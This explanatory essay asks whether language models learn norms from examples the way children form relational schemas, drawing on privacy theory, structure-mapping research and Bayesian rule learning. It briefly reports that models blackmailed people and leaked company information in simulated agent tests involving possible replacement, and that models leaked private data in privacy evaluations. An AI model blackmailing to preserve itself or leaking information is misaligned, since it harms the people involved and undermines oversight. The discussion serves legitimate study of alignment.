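# Do language models learn norms from examples the way children learn relational schemas?

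## What separates learning a norm from learning a surface rule?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies that build these models, which run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, want them to respect norms. A norm is a standard for which actions are permitted, forbidden or required, such as the standard that people should keep confidences. Developers teach norms partly through examples of good conduct. Children also learn many norms from examples, and since the 1980s developmental psychologists have measured what helps a child see past how examples look to the relation they share. Whether the same things help a language model is an open question. Models sometimes learn the principle behind their training examples and sometimes a cruder rule that fits them equally well, and a developer cannot tell which from the training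 examples alone.

### How developers give a model its norms

Training begins with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, so that it gets better at predicting an enormous body of text. A pretrained model can plausibly continue a story about a broken promise, but it does not reliably behave as an assistant. To make it do so, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data.

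In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on demonstrations, which are examples of the desired response to an input. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A model can also pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effect lasts only while the examples stay in the prompt.

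*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to teach a model conduct, in which the developer writes down how the model should behave, then fine-tunes it on demonstrations that fit the document. But models have blackmailed people and leaked company information in simulated settings unlike those in their fine-tuning data. Finding such failures requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses cases that differ in kind from the training cases. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on single-turn conversations, then tested them as a company's email agent with tools and a long record to read, which included signs that the company might replace the agent.

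### Two demonstrations that fit two rules

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on two demonstrations. In one, the assistant declines to give a caller a patient's test result. In the other, it declines to tell an employer about a worker's diagnosis.

One rule that fits both examples is "do not discuss medical information". This is a surface rule, meaning that it depends on wording, topic or format (here, topic) and fits the training examples without capturing the reason behind them. The norm the developer presumably had in mind, "pass information only to those it was meant for", also fits both. More examples of the same kind, such as the assistant declining to tell a neighbor about an operation or a journalist about a senator's prescriptions, would not distinguish the two rules, because both call for refusal. Distinguishing them requires a case where they call for different responses.

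| Request | "Do not discuss medical information" | "Pass information only to those it was meant for" |
|---|---|---|
| A patient, having proved who they are, asks for their own test result | Decline | Answer |
| A specialist who is now treating the patient asks for the result | Decline | Answer |
| A landlord asks a company's payroll assistant for a tenant's salary | Answer | Decline |
| A shop's marketing team asks for the address a buyer gave for a delivery | Answer | Decline |

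In the top two rows, the surface rule makes the assistant refuse a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one, which is called a false refusal. In the bottom two, it makes the assistant leak private information. A developer who tests the assistant only with other strangers asking about other illnesses will see neither error.

The privacy theorist Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, considers it ordinary for landlords to expect financial details from tenants. A tenant who hands over a payslip breaks no norm. The landlord's request in the table is improper because it goes to the employer's payroll assistant without the tenant's knowledge.

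Passing all four cases would rule out the crude medical rule, but it would not prove that the model has learned the norm. A model could pass with a patched rule such as "no medical information except to patients and their doctors, and no salaries or addresses". A finite set of observations always fits more than one rule, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply a famous version of this problem to language models. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. That person's answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives x + y when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5, and the past sums don't favor either answer. Barman and colleagues argue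 that success on an out-of-distribution test only adds more cases to a record that is still finite. They also report an actual example of the problem, in which the models they examined scored near the ceiling on addition at the number lengths covered in training but collapsed on longer numbers.

Taken strictly, the argument is too strong for practical purposes, because it applies equally to children learning addition, and they do learn to add. Barman and colleagues consider Kripke's reply that a community keeps correcting its speakers and so holds them to a rule, whereas a model under test faces a fixed list of judgments. That difference is real, though developers also correct their models between versions. It is enough here to conclude that each well-chosen test case eliminates some rules but no number of cases eliminates all but one, so something in the learner has to narrow the choice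 further.

Li and colleagues trained two copies of a small pretrained model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents that gave different explanations for the same cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on identical chat transcripts that expressed the preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. This is a toy experiment, but because the transcripts were identical, they alone cannot have determined what each copy learned.

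### Why the privacy norm is relational

The difference between the two rules in the example is partly one of structure. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, separated attributes from relations by counting what each applies to. An attribute describes one thing, as in LARGE(x). A relation holds between two or more, as in COLLIDE(x, y). The surface rule needs only an attribute of the information:

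decline if MEDICAL(information)

The norm needs a relation with several places to fill:

decline unless MEANT-FOR(information, person concerned, holder, recipient, purpose)

Changing one role at a time, with the others fixed, shows that each of them matters.

- **Recipient.** The test result may go to the patient and not to the caller.
- **Person concerned.** The patient may have their own result and not that of the person in the next bed, so "is a patient" is not the property that makes someone a proper recipient.
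- **Holder.** The tenant may tell the landlord the salary; the payroll assistant may not.
- **Purpose.** A delivery team may have the buyer's address to bring a parcel, but not to send advertisements.

A list of approved topics or approved people cannot reproduce these judgments, because whether someone or something fits one role depends on who or what fills the others.

Nissenbaum's theory, contextual integrity, has much the same structure. It describes a privacy norm using five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the "transmission principle", the condition under which the information moves, such as consent or confidentiality. Purpose is not among the five. Anupam Datta, who helped formalize the theory, urged Nissenbaum to add the use of the information because American health and financial privacy rules mention it so often, and Nissenbaum wrote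 of being "increasingly persuaded". *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) already treats purpose as one of the questions to ask when applying the theory. The surface rule works as often as it does because it keeps one parameter of the real norm, the type of information, though it ignores the rest.

The theory also explains why the norm exists. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, and then medicine cannot serve its purpose. By the same reasoning, information about an infectious disease may sometimes go to public health officials against a patient's wishes. "Meant for" is therefore shorthand for the purpose of sharing the information, and the wishes of the person concerned are only part of that purpose.

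Models can get some of the roles right and others wrong. The delivery-address case comes from *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, by Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), who had language models play both sides of a text conversation, one holding private information and the other trying to get it. They used four types of scenario. When the private information is a home address, the asker might be a fellow shopper in a chat about laptops, a courier firm's employee in that same chat, or, after a purchase, the marketing team or the delivery team. Only the delivery team should get the address, so a model that always refuses handles the first three types correctly but gets every case of the fourth wrong.

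Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved less crudely in the baseline runs. It always refused in the fellow-shopper type of scenario and always shared in the delivery-team type. It leaked more often to askers like the marketing team, who needed the information for a real process, than to askers like the courier's employee, who did not. This looks like part of a norm, because the model's responses seem to have depended on whether the information was needed but too little on who was asking. The comparison is only suggestive, since the scenario types differ in more than one detail.

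A learner who has the whole pattern of roles in place has what psychologists call a relational schema, a mental structure that keeps the relations several examples share and drops the particular objects in them. In Gentner and Medina's account, in *Similarity and the development of rules* (1998), variables replace the objects, and the learner can then apply the schema as a rule. Halford and Busby Grant tested for this directly in *Acquisition of structured knowledge without instruction*. Their participants learned a structure with no explanation, either by completing instances of it or by memorizing them, and then had to apply it to new elements and generate instances they had never seen. A similar test of the privacy norm could replace the medical setting with a school, so that only the roles can guide the answer. For example, a teacher's assistant holds a pupil's grades, and both the pupil's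 parents and a neighbor ask for them.

Gentner warned that one can logically rewrite a relation among three things as an attribute of one larger thing. For instance, one could define IMPROPER-DISCLOSURE(x), where x is a whole situation. Calling a norm relational is therefore a claim about how a learner represents the situation, which logic alone does not settle.

### When the surface rule is the right one

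Many norms are not relational in this sense. An instruction to write every date with the day first depends only on the date's format. Gentner and Medina give "dial 9 for an outside line" as an example of a concrete rule. In such cases, a learner who has the surface rule has learned the whole norm.

A surface rule can be the better policy even when the norm is relational. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's guide to how its models should behave, generally favors judgment over rules but makes a case for clear rules when errors are severe, when judgment may not be robust, or when the lack of a firm commitment invites manipulation. All three conditions plausibly apply to a phone assistant that cannot verify who is calling. In one of Ebead and colleagues' conversations, a model playing a citizenship applicant asks a supposed immigration officer for proof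 of identity. He replies that the secure portal requires her Social Security number, warns that delay threatens her status, and gets the number. A rule against giving the number to anyone who asks in a chat would have stopped him.

Such a rule prevents a patient from getting their own result. Askell and colleagues suspect that learning a rule can also affect a model more broadly. A model that learns always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this does not serve the person, might generalize to being the sort of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs. They offer this as their present understanding and cite no experiment for it in that passage. A developer may reasonably want either the rule or the norm, and needs to know which one the training produced.

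### Three meanings of "the way children do"

To say that a model learns a norm the way children do can mean three things, and each calls for different evidence.

Saying that models learn norms the way children do can mean that both reach the **same result**, giving the same verdicts on new cases after comparable examples. A test of this must present both with cases where the norm and the surface rule lead to different verdicts. Agreement about a patient who wants their own test result is therefore stronger evidence than agreement about a hundred callers who want someone else's. Even then, a right answer can come from a wrong rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a colored-grid puzzle in which OpenAI's o3 model missed the role of a gray template and proposed deleting the most frequent color. That rule fit the demonstrations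 only because gray happened to be the most frequent color in each. In other puzzles, models produced a separate rule for each demonstration instead of a general one.

Saying that models learn the way children do can mean that both have the **same sensitivity to the data**. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild both give 125 for 68 plus 57, but only the child's answer depends on the sums a teacher chose. Testing for this sensitivity therefore takes more than matching people's answers. It requires experiments that change one feature of the examples, such as their variety or order, and check whether children and models improve or get worse together. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports fine-tuning a model on people's responses in a rule-learning task, after which the model's answers tracked theirs closely. In a further test, 20 of the 112 rules were withheld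 from the fine-tuning to check that the model had not merely absorbed statistics peculiar to each rule. That is a sensible control, but the resemblance still comes from training on human answers, so it cannot show that a model without such training would respond to examples as people do.

The strongest reading of the comparison is that models and children learn by the same mechanism. For children, a leading candidate is structural alignment, which means matching two examples by the roles their parts play. Behavior alone can't show that a model uses the same mechanism, so researchers have to look inside it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests they might look for a procedure in the network that generates the correct outputs for a whole class of inputs, rather than a store of memorized input-output pairs. Finding one would be good evidence that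 the model has a principle, but it wouldn't show how the model acquired it, since a network could develop a general procedure without ever aligning two examples.

Researchers would also have to show that the internal representations they find govern the model's behavior. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) reports that models' internal activity distinguished proper from improper disclosures almost perfectly, yet the same models leaked private information in up to 42.5% of behavioral scenarios. In a more telling experiment, researchers would change only the model's internal representation of the recipient and test whether its decision to share changes.

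## How do comparison and varied examples lead children to relational schemas?

Structural alignment is the core of structure-mapping theory, which Gentner proposed in 1983 as an account of analogy. Psychologists have since tested the theory on infants, schoolchildren and adults, mostly using spatial patterns, invented words and puzzles. The findings therefore apply to norms only by extension, but they show that two learners can see the same examples and learn different rules.

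### How two examples line up

In structure-mapping theory, a learner represents an example as objects and predicates. The predicates include attributes, relations and higher-order relations. Higher-order relations link whole statements, as when CAUSE links one event to another. Gentner, Rattermann and colleagues, in *Two Forces in the Development of Relational Similarity*, stress that these representations capture how a person construes a situation at the moment. The same person may construe it differently on another day, which changes the result of the comparison.

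Here are two invented stories about secrets. In the first, Mia confides to Tom where she hid her diary. Tom tells Leo. This makes Mia sad, so she stops confiding in Tom. In the second, Tom confides to Ava what present he bought for his sister. Ava tells Zoe, which makes Tom sad. Tom is small and red-haired in both stories.

| First story | Second story |
|---|---|
| SMALL(Tom), RED-HAIRED(Tom) | SMALL(Tom), RED-HAIRED(Tom) |
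| CONFIDE(Mia, Tom, hiding place) | CONFIDE(Tom, Ava, present) |
| TELL(Tom, Leo, hiding place) | TELL(Ava, Zoe, present) |
| CAUSE(TELL(Tom, Leo, hiding place), SAD(Mia)) | CAUSE(TELL(Ava, Zoe, present), SAD(Tom)) |
| CAUSE(SAD(Mia), STOP-CONFIDING(Mia, Tom)) | |

A learner does not need to know the point of the comparison in advance. The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a computer program that implements the theory, starts by pairing every predicate in one example with every identical predicate in the other. Here it pairs CONFIDE with CONFIDE, TELL with TELL, SAD with SAD, and the two descriptions of Tom. It also pairs each CAUSE in the first story with the only CAUSE in the second, although at most one of these pairings can be right.

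The program then discards inconsistent combinations of matches. Under a constraint called parallel connectivity, if two statements correspond, whatever fills their matching slots must correspond as well. Pairing the two CONFIDE statements therefore matches Mia with Tom, Tom with Ava, and the hiding place with the present. These matches are consistent with those from the two TELL statements, which pair Tom with Ava and Leo with Zoe, and from the two SAD statements, which pair Mia with Tom. The program drops the first story's last CAUSE because matching it to the second story's CAUSE would require matching SAD with TELL.

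One-to-one matching allows each element at most one partner. Tom looks like the Tom in the other example but has the same role as Ava, so there are two rival interpretations. Matching by looks preserves "small" and "red-haired" but none of the relations, while matching by role preserves the confiding, the telling, the sadness and the causal link between them.

SME chooses between interpretations by systematicity, which means it favors connected systems of relations over the same number of isolated matches. Each matched statement passes part of its score down to its parts, so statements that belong to a larger matching structure score higher. The role-based interpretation scores highest here. SME then carries over anything in the first story that attaches to the shared structure and has no counterpart in the second. This produces the candidate inference that Tom will stop confiding in Ava.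 The inference may be false.

Replacing the matched people and secrets with variables leaves a relational schema:

CONFIDE(x, y, s)
TELL(y, z, s)
CAUSE(TELL(y, z, s), SAD(x))

This schema describes what happens when people pass on confidences, but it does not yet include a rule against doing so. A child who has it must still learn that rule from some other source.

Similar looks sometimes outweigh matching roles. Psychologists call a pair like the two stories, where similar things play different roles, a cross-mapping. Gentner and colleagues gave SME a cross-mapping made of two rows of three circles. Each row shrank from one end to the other, and the middle circle of one row was the same size as the largest circle of the other. The role-based interpretation scored 16.50 and the object-based one 11.50. When the researchers gave the objects many more attributes, the object-based interpretation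 scored higher.

Adults behave in much the same way. In experiments by Arthur Markman and Gentner, adults saw two pictures and had to say which object in one went best with an object in the other. They generally picked the look-alike, but those who had first rated how similar the two pictures were chose the object in the same role significantly more often. Judging similarity had led them to align the scenes, even though they weren't told to look for relations. But when the pictures showed detailed things such as globes and faces instead of plain shapes, people tended to choose the look-alike even after the rating.

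### Seeing two examples and comparing them

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked college students how a doctor could use rays to destroy a stomach tumor, given that rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions at once. Some students first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at the same time. *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) reports that typically about 10% of students solve the problem without the story, about 30% after reading it, and about 75% once the experimenter suggests using it. Most students could therefore apply the analogy but did not notice it without the suggestion.

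In 1983 Gick and Holyoak gave some students a second story with the same solution, in which a fire chief has people surround a blaze and throw buckets of water on it at the same time. Other students read one such story and an unrelated one. Everyone summarized both stories and described how they were alike. The students with two matching stories solved the tumor problem significantly more often, both before and after the hint. Among them, those whose descriptions captured more of the shared solution were more likely to solve the problem.

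Since all these students compared their stories, the experiment could not separate the effect of comparing from that of having two good examples. *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989) separated them by asking only some of its 77 students to describe the similarities between the stories. Among students who read two matching stories, 47% of those who compared them found the solution without a hint, against 16% of those who only read and summarized them. After the hint the difference disappeared, with totals of 68% and 74%, so comparison seems to have helped students recognize that the solution applied, rather than helping them carry it out.

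In a second experiment, the benefit of comparison disappeared when students spent half an hour on a questionnaire for an unrelated study before seeing the tumor problem. Of the students who had compared the stories, 11% solved it unprompted, against 10% of the others. After a week, the figures were 7% and 6%. In later experiments, Catrambone and Holyoak did get students to solve the problem unprompted after a week, but they needed three stories instead of two, detailed questions about the relevant parts of the stories, and a tumor problem reworded to highlight its similarity to the stories.

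Holyoak and Koh also distinguish surface from structure differently than Gentner does. They call a feature structural if changing it would change whether the solution works, no matter how many things the predicate applies to. The difference between a fortress and a tumor is on the surface, but the number of ray sources is structural, because a doctor with only one source could not send rays from several sides. This definition is closer to the distinction between a norm and a surface rule, since it depends on the reason for an action as well as the form of the description.

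The advantage of comparing examples over merely seeing them is larger still in preschoolers. Christie and Gentner (2010), in *Where Hypotheses Come From*, showed children pictures of animals in unfamiliar arrangements, such as a black cat directly above an otherwise identical white cat, and gave each arrangement an invented name ("this is a jiggy"). The child then had to pick another jiggy from two options, one showing new animals in the same arrangement (a black bird above a white bird) and the other showing animals from the examples in a different arrangement. Among 56 children aged three and four, those who had seen a single jiggy chose the matching arrangement 14% of the time, compared with 60% for those who had seen two together, the second with dogs in place of cats.

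Another experiment, with 45 three-year-olds, added a third group. These children saw both examples under the same name, but they saw them one after the other and were not invited to compare them.

| What the three-year-olds saw | Choices of the matching arrangement |
|---|---|
| One example | 9% |
| Two examples, one after the other | 27% |
| Two examples together, with the question "Can you see why these are both jiggies?" | 72% |

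The 27% was not reliably different from the 9%. This is hard to reconcile with the view that children start with several hypotheses about a word and use later examples to eliminate the wrong ones. A jiggy made of dogs rules out "jiggy means cats" whether it appears after the first example or beside it. Christie and Gentner conclude that the children who saw the pictures in turn had not seriously considered the relational hypothesis, and that comparison produces it. They don't reject hypothesis testing. Bayesian accounts, including those that rely on the size principle (a preference for the narrowest hypothesis that fits the examples), explain how a learner chooses among hypotheses, and comparison could explain where some of them come from.

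The experiment doesn't settle whether seeing the pictures side by side or hearing the question made the difference, because children in the comparing group did both. Christie and Gentner rule out forgetting because ten of the children who saw the examples one at a time later recognized 98% of them. But the recognition test paired each old picture with a new one that showed different animals in a different arrangement. A child could have forgotten the arrangement in the first picture before the second appeared and still passed the test by remembering only the animals.

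Infants and young children can also learn relational patterns from a long enough series of examples shown one at a time. Christie and Gentner don't think children must see the examples side by side. Whether children align successive examples probably depends on how alike the examples look, how much time passes between them, and how much the child already knows.

The 45-percentage-point benefit of comparison is not a reliable estimate of its usual effect, because it comes from small groups tested immediately on tasks designed to make objects and relations compete. The students' advantage shrank from 31 points to one after they spent half an hour on something else. The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. *Spatial Alignment Facilitates Visual Comparison in Children* (Zheng, Matlen and Gentner, 2022) describes a study in which fifth graders learning about ratios understood the principle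 better when the worked examples stayed on the board together than when they appeared one at a time.

### Why younger children match objects

The three-year-olds who chose the familiar animals were typical of their age. Gentner and Rattermann (1991) described a "career of similarity" in which children first notice overall resemblance, then resemblance between objects, and later resemblance between relations. Psychologists call the last step the relational shift. When asked how a tape recorder is like a camera, six-year-olds tend to say that both are black or made of metal, while nine-year-olds and adults say that both record something for later. Children have the same difficulty with verbs, whose meanings are relational. *The role of comparison in structure learning* (Christie, Gentner and colleagues, 2012) reports that children under four easily extend a new noun to similar objects, while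 even four-year-olds tend not to extend a new verb to the same action with a different object.

One explanation is that young children lack the mental capacity to hold enough relations in mind at once. Graeme Halford argued that children can match single relations from about age two, systems of two relations from four or five, and larger systems only from about eleven. Gentner and colleagues argue instead that children mainly lack knowledge of the relevant relations, and point out that the shift to matching by relations comes at very different ages in different domains. Four-year-olds do as well as adults when asked where a tree's knee would be, presumably because they know bodies well.

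Even infants seem to go through a small relational shift. Kolstad and Baillargeon showed babies salt being poured into one container and then into another. At five and a half months, babies looked longer when the new container differed only in appearance, while at ten and a half months they looked longer when it looked familiar but had no bottom. Holyoak, Junn and Billman (1984), in *Development of Analogical Problem-Solving Skill*, found that preschoolers could use a story to solve an analogous problem if the mapping between the two solutions was simple.

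Differences between domains can't settle the dispute, because some relations may be more complex than others. A better test is to hold age constant and teach some of the children. Mary Jo Rattermann, Gentner and Judy DeLoache did this with a hiding game. The experimenter and the child each had a row of three objects arranged by size. The child watched the experimenter find a sticker under one of her objects. Another sticker was hidden under the object of the same relative size in the child's row. The objects were cross-mapped, so the child's exact copy of the experimenter's object was in a different position and was the wrong choice.

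With plain pots and boxes, three-year-olds found the sticker on the first try 54% of the time. With detailed objects such as a toy house and a colorful mug, they found it 32% of the time and chose the identical object 42% of the time. Guessing among three objects would also find the sticker about a third of the time, but the children's preference for the identical object shows that they were not guessing.

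The researchers then taught other three-year-olds to call the objects in each row Daddy, Mommy and Baby. These children scored 89% with the plain objects and 79% with the detailed ones, about the level of untrained five-year-olds, who scored 95% and 68%. They kept this advantage with new objects after the experimenter stopped using the words. Invented names such as "gimli" and "fantan" did not help, so a name alone was not enough. The family words seem to have given the children a familiar relation they could use to organize the row.

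Gentner and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the change comes from knowledge rather than maturation, since a few words made three-year-olds perform like children two years older. They also report that SME shifts from object matches to relational matches when they add knowledge of the relation and leave the matching process unchanged. These results are enough to reject a fixed age limit, but they don't show that capacity is irrelevant. Halford allows that knowledge can pack several pieces of information into one, and a familiar family pattern might do this. Gentner and Medina note that adults, who normally prefer relational matches, turn to object matches under time pressure. The adults haven't lost any knowledge, so the effort of alignment must matter too.

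Words also help when the relation is new to the child, at least from about age four. Anggoro, Gentner and Klibanoff (2005), in *How to Go from Nest to Home*, taught children relational categories, whose members have little in common except a relation to something else. The experimenter showed them a man with a house and a bird with a nest. Half the children heard that the house is "the blick for the man" and the nest "the blick for the bird". The other half heard that the house goes with the man, and that the nest goes with the bird "the same way". All the children then chose whether a doghouse, a bone or another dog belonged with a dog.

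Six-year-olds chose the doghouse, or its equivalent in other sets, 82% of the time with the new word and 65% without it. For four-year-olds the figures were 67% and 47%. Three-year-olds did no better than the 33% expected from guessing, with or without the word.

A shared word helps partly because it prompts comparison. In an experiment that Zheng and colleagues describe, four-year-olds saw a bicycle and a tricycle and had to pick another of the same kind. They were more likely to choose a skateboard over a pair of round glasses if both examples had been called "blickets" than if one had been called a "blicket" and the other a "daxen". The adult's choice of words also matters. Christie and colleagues gave children three sets of labels for positions on shelves or similar three-level structures, and found that ordered sets such as "top, middle, bottom" helped them carry a relation from one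 structure to another.

The knowledge account therefore allows for considerable cultural variation, since languages name different relations. Christie and Gentner give the example of screwing a cap onto a jar. English speakers use "put on", which depends on support against gravity, whereas Korean speakers use a verb that depends on tight fit. If words draw children's attention to relations, children who grow up with different languages should find different relations easy. The age at which children make the shift may also vary for reasons other than language. The children Christie and Gentner tested came from mostly white, middle- to upper-middle-class families around Chicago, and the theory doesn't require children elsewhere to make the shift at the same ages.

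### When variety helps and when likeness does

Alignment preserves whatever two examples share, relevant or not. For instance, the assistant's refusals to the caller and the employer share a medical topic as well as an improper recipient. Comparing them will not remove the topic, but adding a case about a salary would. This is the basic argument for variety. Zheng and colleagues note that comparing distant examples supports broader generalization, but only if the child can align them. Close examples are easy to align but leave a more concrete result.

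A large literature supports the benefit of varied examples. In *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022) conclude that variable input usually makes learning harder at first but later leads to more general and robust performance. They note that researchers in many fields have rediscovered this principle under different names. The review covers more than 150 studies on subjects from language and face recognition to motor skills, according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *The role of variability* (2022).

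Rebecca Gómez's *Variability and Detection of Invariant Structure* (2002) shows how variety can expose a relation. Gómez played adults and 18-month-olds strings of three invented words, such as "pel kicey jic", from two artificial languages. In each language, the first word predicted the third. Both languages allowed the same words to stand next to each other, so learners could tell them apart only by the link between the first and third words. Gómez varied the number of words that could appear in the middle.

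If there are only a few middle words, a listener hears "pel kicey" repeatedly and can rely on neighboring pairs. Adding more middle words makes each neighboring pair rare, while "pel" and "jic" still occur together. Both adults and infants learned the link between "pel" and "jic" only when the middle word was least predictable. Varying the irrelevant middle word had made that link stand out. However, the infants had learned a link between particular words, not a schema that could apply to words they had never heard.

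Varied training can also help without teaching a general schema, because it can include cases closer to the test. Gorman and Goldstone (2022), in *An instance-based model account of the benefits of varied practice*, point out that much research on variability has not accounted for how similar the training cases are to the test cases. Someone who practices throwing from several distances is more likely to have practiced near the distance used in the test, and the advantage may come from remembering those throws. Gorman and Goldstone studied a simple projectile-launching task, where similarity is mostly a matter of distance. Surface similarity to remembered examples cannot explain Christie and Gentner's result, because the familiar animals appeared in the wrong answer. But it could explain the benefit in any study where varied training also brings the learner closer to the test.

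Thibaut and Witt (2023) taught children new nouns, some for objects and some for relations, and varied both the distance between training examples and the distance from those examples to the test items. Among children who compared examples, performance was best when the training examples were far apart and the test items were near. Variety in training helped, but the distance to the new case still mattered. Thibaut and Witt argue that these distances affect which categories children build and how willing they are to accept a remote member.

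Comparing two members of a category helps children look past appearance even when the two look alike, a finding that Namy and Gentner (2002) followed up in *Making a Silk Purse Out of Two Sow's Ears*. Children who see only a bicycle or only a tricycle tend to choose glasses, which also have round parts, as the match. When children compared the bicycle and the tricycle, more of them chose a skateboard. If comparison just added up shared features, the round parts should have made the glasses more attractive. Aligning two things that look alike seems to bring out less visible relations as well, such as that people ride both.

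Similarity between examples especially helps children find the one difference that matters, because it leaves few other differences to mistake for the cause. In a study that Zheng and colleagues describe, children aged six to eight compared two model buildings, one with a diagonal brace and one with a horizontal crosspiece, and wiggled them to see which was stronger. All the children could tell, but those whose two buildings were otherwise very similar were much more likely to use a diagonal brace in a later task than those whose buildings differed in many ways.

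Surface similarity also helps people remember an example when they need it. Holyoak and Koh gave students a problem about using lasers to repair a filament inside a sealed lightbulb, without a hint. The solution is again to aim several weak beams from different directions. Of the 21 students who had discussed the tumor problem in their psychology class three to seven days earlier, 81% found it, compared with 10% of the 10 students who had not studied that problem. Lasers are much more like X-rays than soldiers are, which is probably why these students succeeded after several days, while Catrambone and Holyoak's failed after half an hour.

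### Similar pairs first, different pairs later

If close examples are easy to align and distant ones generalize better, a teacher might start with close examples to prepare the child for distant ones. Gentner and her colleagues call this progressive alignment. The clearest test comes from experiments that Laura Kotovsky and Gentner published in 1996, which Gentner and colleagues also report.

Children saw a row of three shapes and chose which of two other rows was more like it. The first row might be symmetrical in size, such as a large square between two small ones. One option had the same pattern, and the other had that option's shapes in a jumbled order, so children couldn't find the match from the individual shapes alone. The matching row also varied in size in the easy trials, but in the harder ones it varied in darkness, for example a dark square between two light ones. The researchers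 also made some trials harder by reversing the direction of change, so that small–large–small had to match large–small–large.

When both rows varied in size, or both in darkness, and changed in the same direction, four-year-olds chose the matching pattern 68% of the time. When one row varied in size and the other in darkness, they chose it 49% of the time, which is chance. The rates for these two conditions were 90% and 75% among six-year-olds, and 96% and 90% among eight-year-olds.

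Kotovsky and Gentner then gave four-year-olds the same trials in a different order, with all the same-dimension trials first. Performance on the size-to-darkness trials rose from 49% to 60%, only marginally above chance. The rise was much larger among children who understood the same-dimension trials, defined as getting at least three-quarters of them right. These children chose correctly on 80% of the size-to-darkness trials, compared with 48% for children who met the same standard when the trials were mixed. This makes it harder to say that the successful children were simply cleverer, but the 80% comes from only five children. Extra practice does not seem to explain the gain, since doubling the number of trials with size alone was not enough. Children needed concentrated practice with both size and darkness.

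Gentner and colleagues suggest that the easy trials changed how children represented the differences. A young child may treat "darker than" and "bigger than" as two unrelated wholes:

DARKER(a, b)
BIGGER(a, b)

Nothing in these two statements matches, so alignment has nothing to work with. Repeated comparison within each dimension may lead the child to separate the dimension from the comparison:

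GREATER(darkness(a), darkness(b))
GREATER(size(a), size(b))

Both patterns now contain GREATER, so they can line up. Gentner and colleagues call this change re-representation. Their simulations show what follows from the change but not how a child makes it, so this part of the account is still a conjecture.

Labels can also help children learn relational schemas. In another experiment, Kotovsky and Gentner taught twelve four-year-olds to sort single rows into "even" for symmetrical ones and "more-and-more" for rows that grew or shrank steadily. The five children who learned the labels well later chose the right pattern in 72% of the size-to-darkness trials, compared with 59% for all twelve.

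Anggoro and colleagues combined labels with progressive alignment for three-year-olds, who had failed earlier to learn what a blick was. Forty children saw a watermelon with a knife, then an orange with a knife, then a tree with a saw and a log with an ax. In the test they chose scissors, a pencil or more paper to go with a sheet of paper. Children who heard the new word throughout chose the relational match, scissors, 54% of the time, well above the 33% expected by chance. Children who heard only that the things went together "in the same way" chose it 41% of the time. The difference just reached significance on a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction.

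This result does not isolate the effect of order. The three-year-olds saw four pairs, while the earlier group saw two, and the experimenter swept her hand across the cards to point out the parallels. No group saw the same four pairs in a different order. Kotovsky and Gentner's experiment is better evidence about order because it kept the trials the same and changed only their sequence.

The sequence also shows why the close pairs are not enough on their own. A child who had seen only the watermelon and the orange could reasonably conclude that "blick" means knife, but the saw and the ax rule that out.

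## How do children infer what a norm covers from a few cases?

The saw and the ax helped because they ruled something out, and children rarely get that kind of help with norms. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of family conversations which found that parents seldom teach moral rules explicitly, and that when they do, they mostly say "no!" or "don't!" A child who hears "don't!" learns that one action was wrong, but still has to work out which other actions the norm covers and who has to follow it. Adults almost never list the actions it doesn't cover.

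The philosopher Shaun Nichols and several colleagues argue that children infer what a norm covers from a few cases by using a form of statistical inference that they also use to learn words. Their account starts with a learner who already has some candidate rules in mind, roughly where Christie and Gentner's account of comparison ends.

### How four cases can favor a narrow rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence has come in:

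p(h | D) = p(D | h) p(h) / Σ p(D | h′) p(h′)

Here h is one candidate rule, D is the set of cases seen so far, and the sum runs over every candidate. The prior, p(h), is the rule's probability before any of these cases were seen. The likelihood, p(D | h), is the probability of seeing exactly these cases if h is the rule.

The size principle follows from the likelihood. If each case is a random draw from everything a rule covers, a rule that covers few cases gives each of them a higher probability. For n independent draws,

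p(D | h) = [1 / size(h)]ⁿ

May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates this with a friend who picks a die with six to ten sides and rolls it twelve times, never getting more than five. A ten-sided die could produce those rolls, but a six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to produce them.

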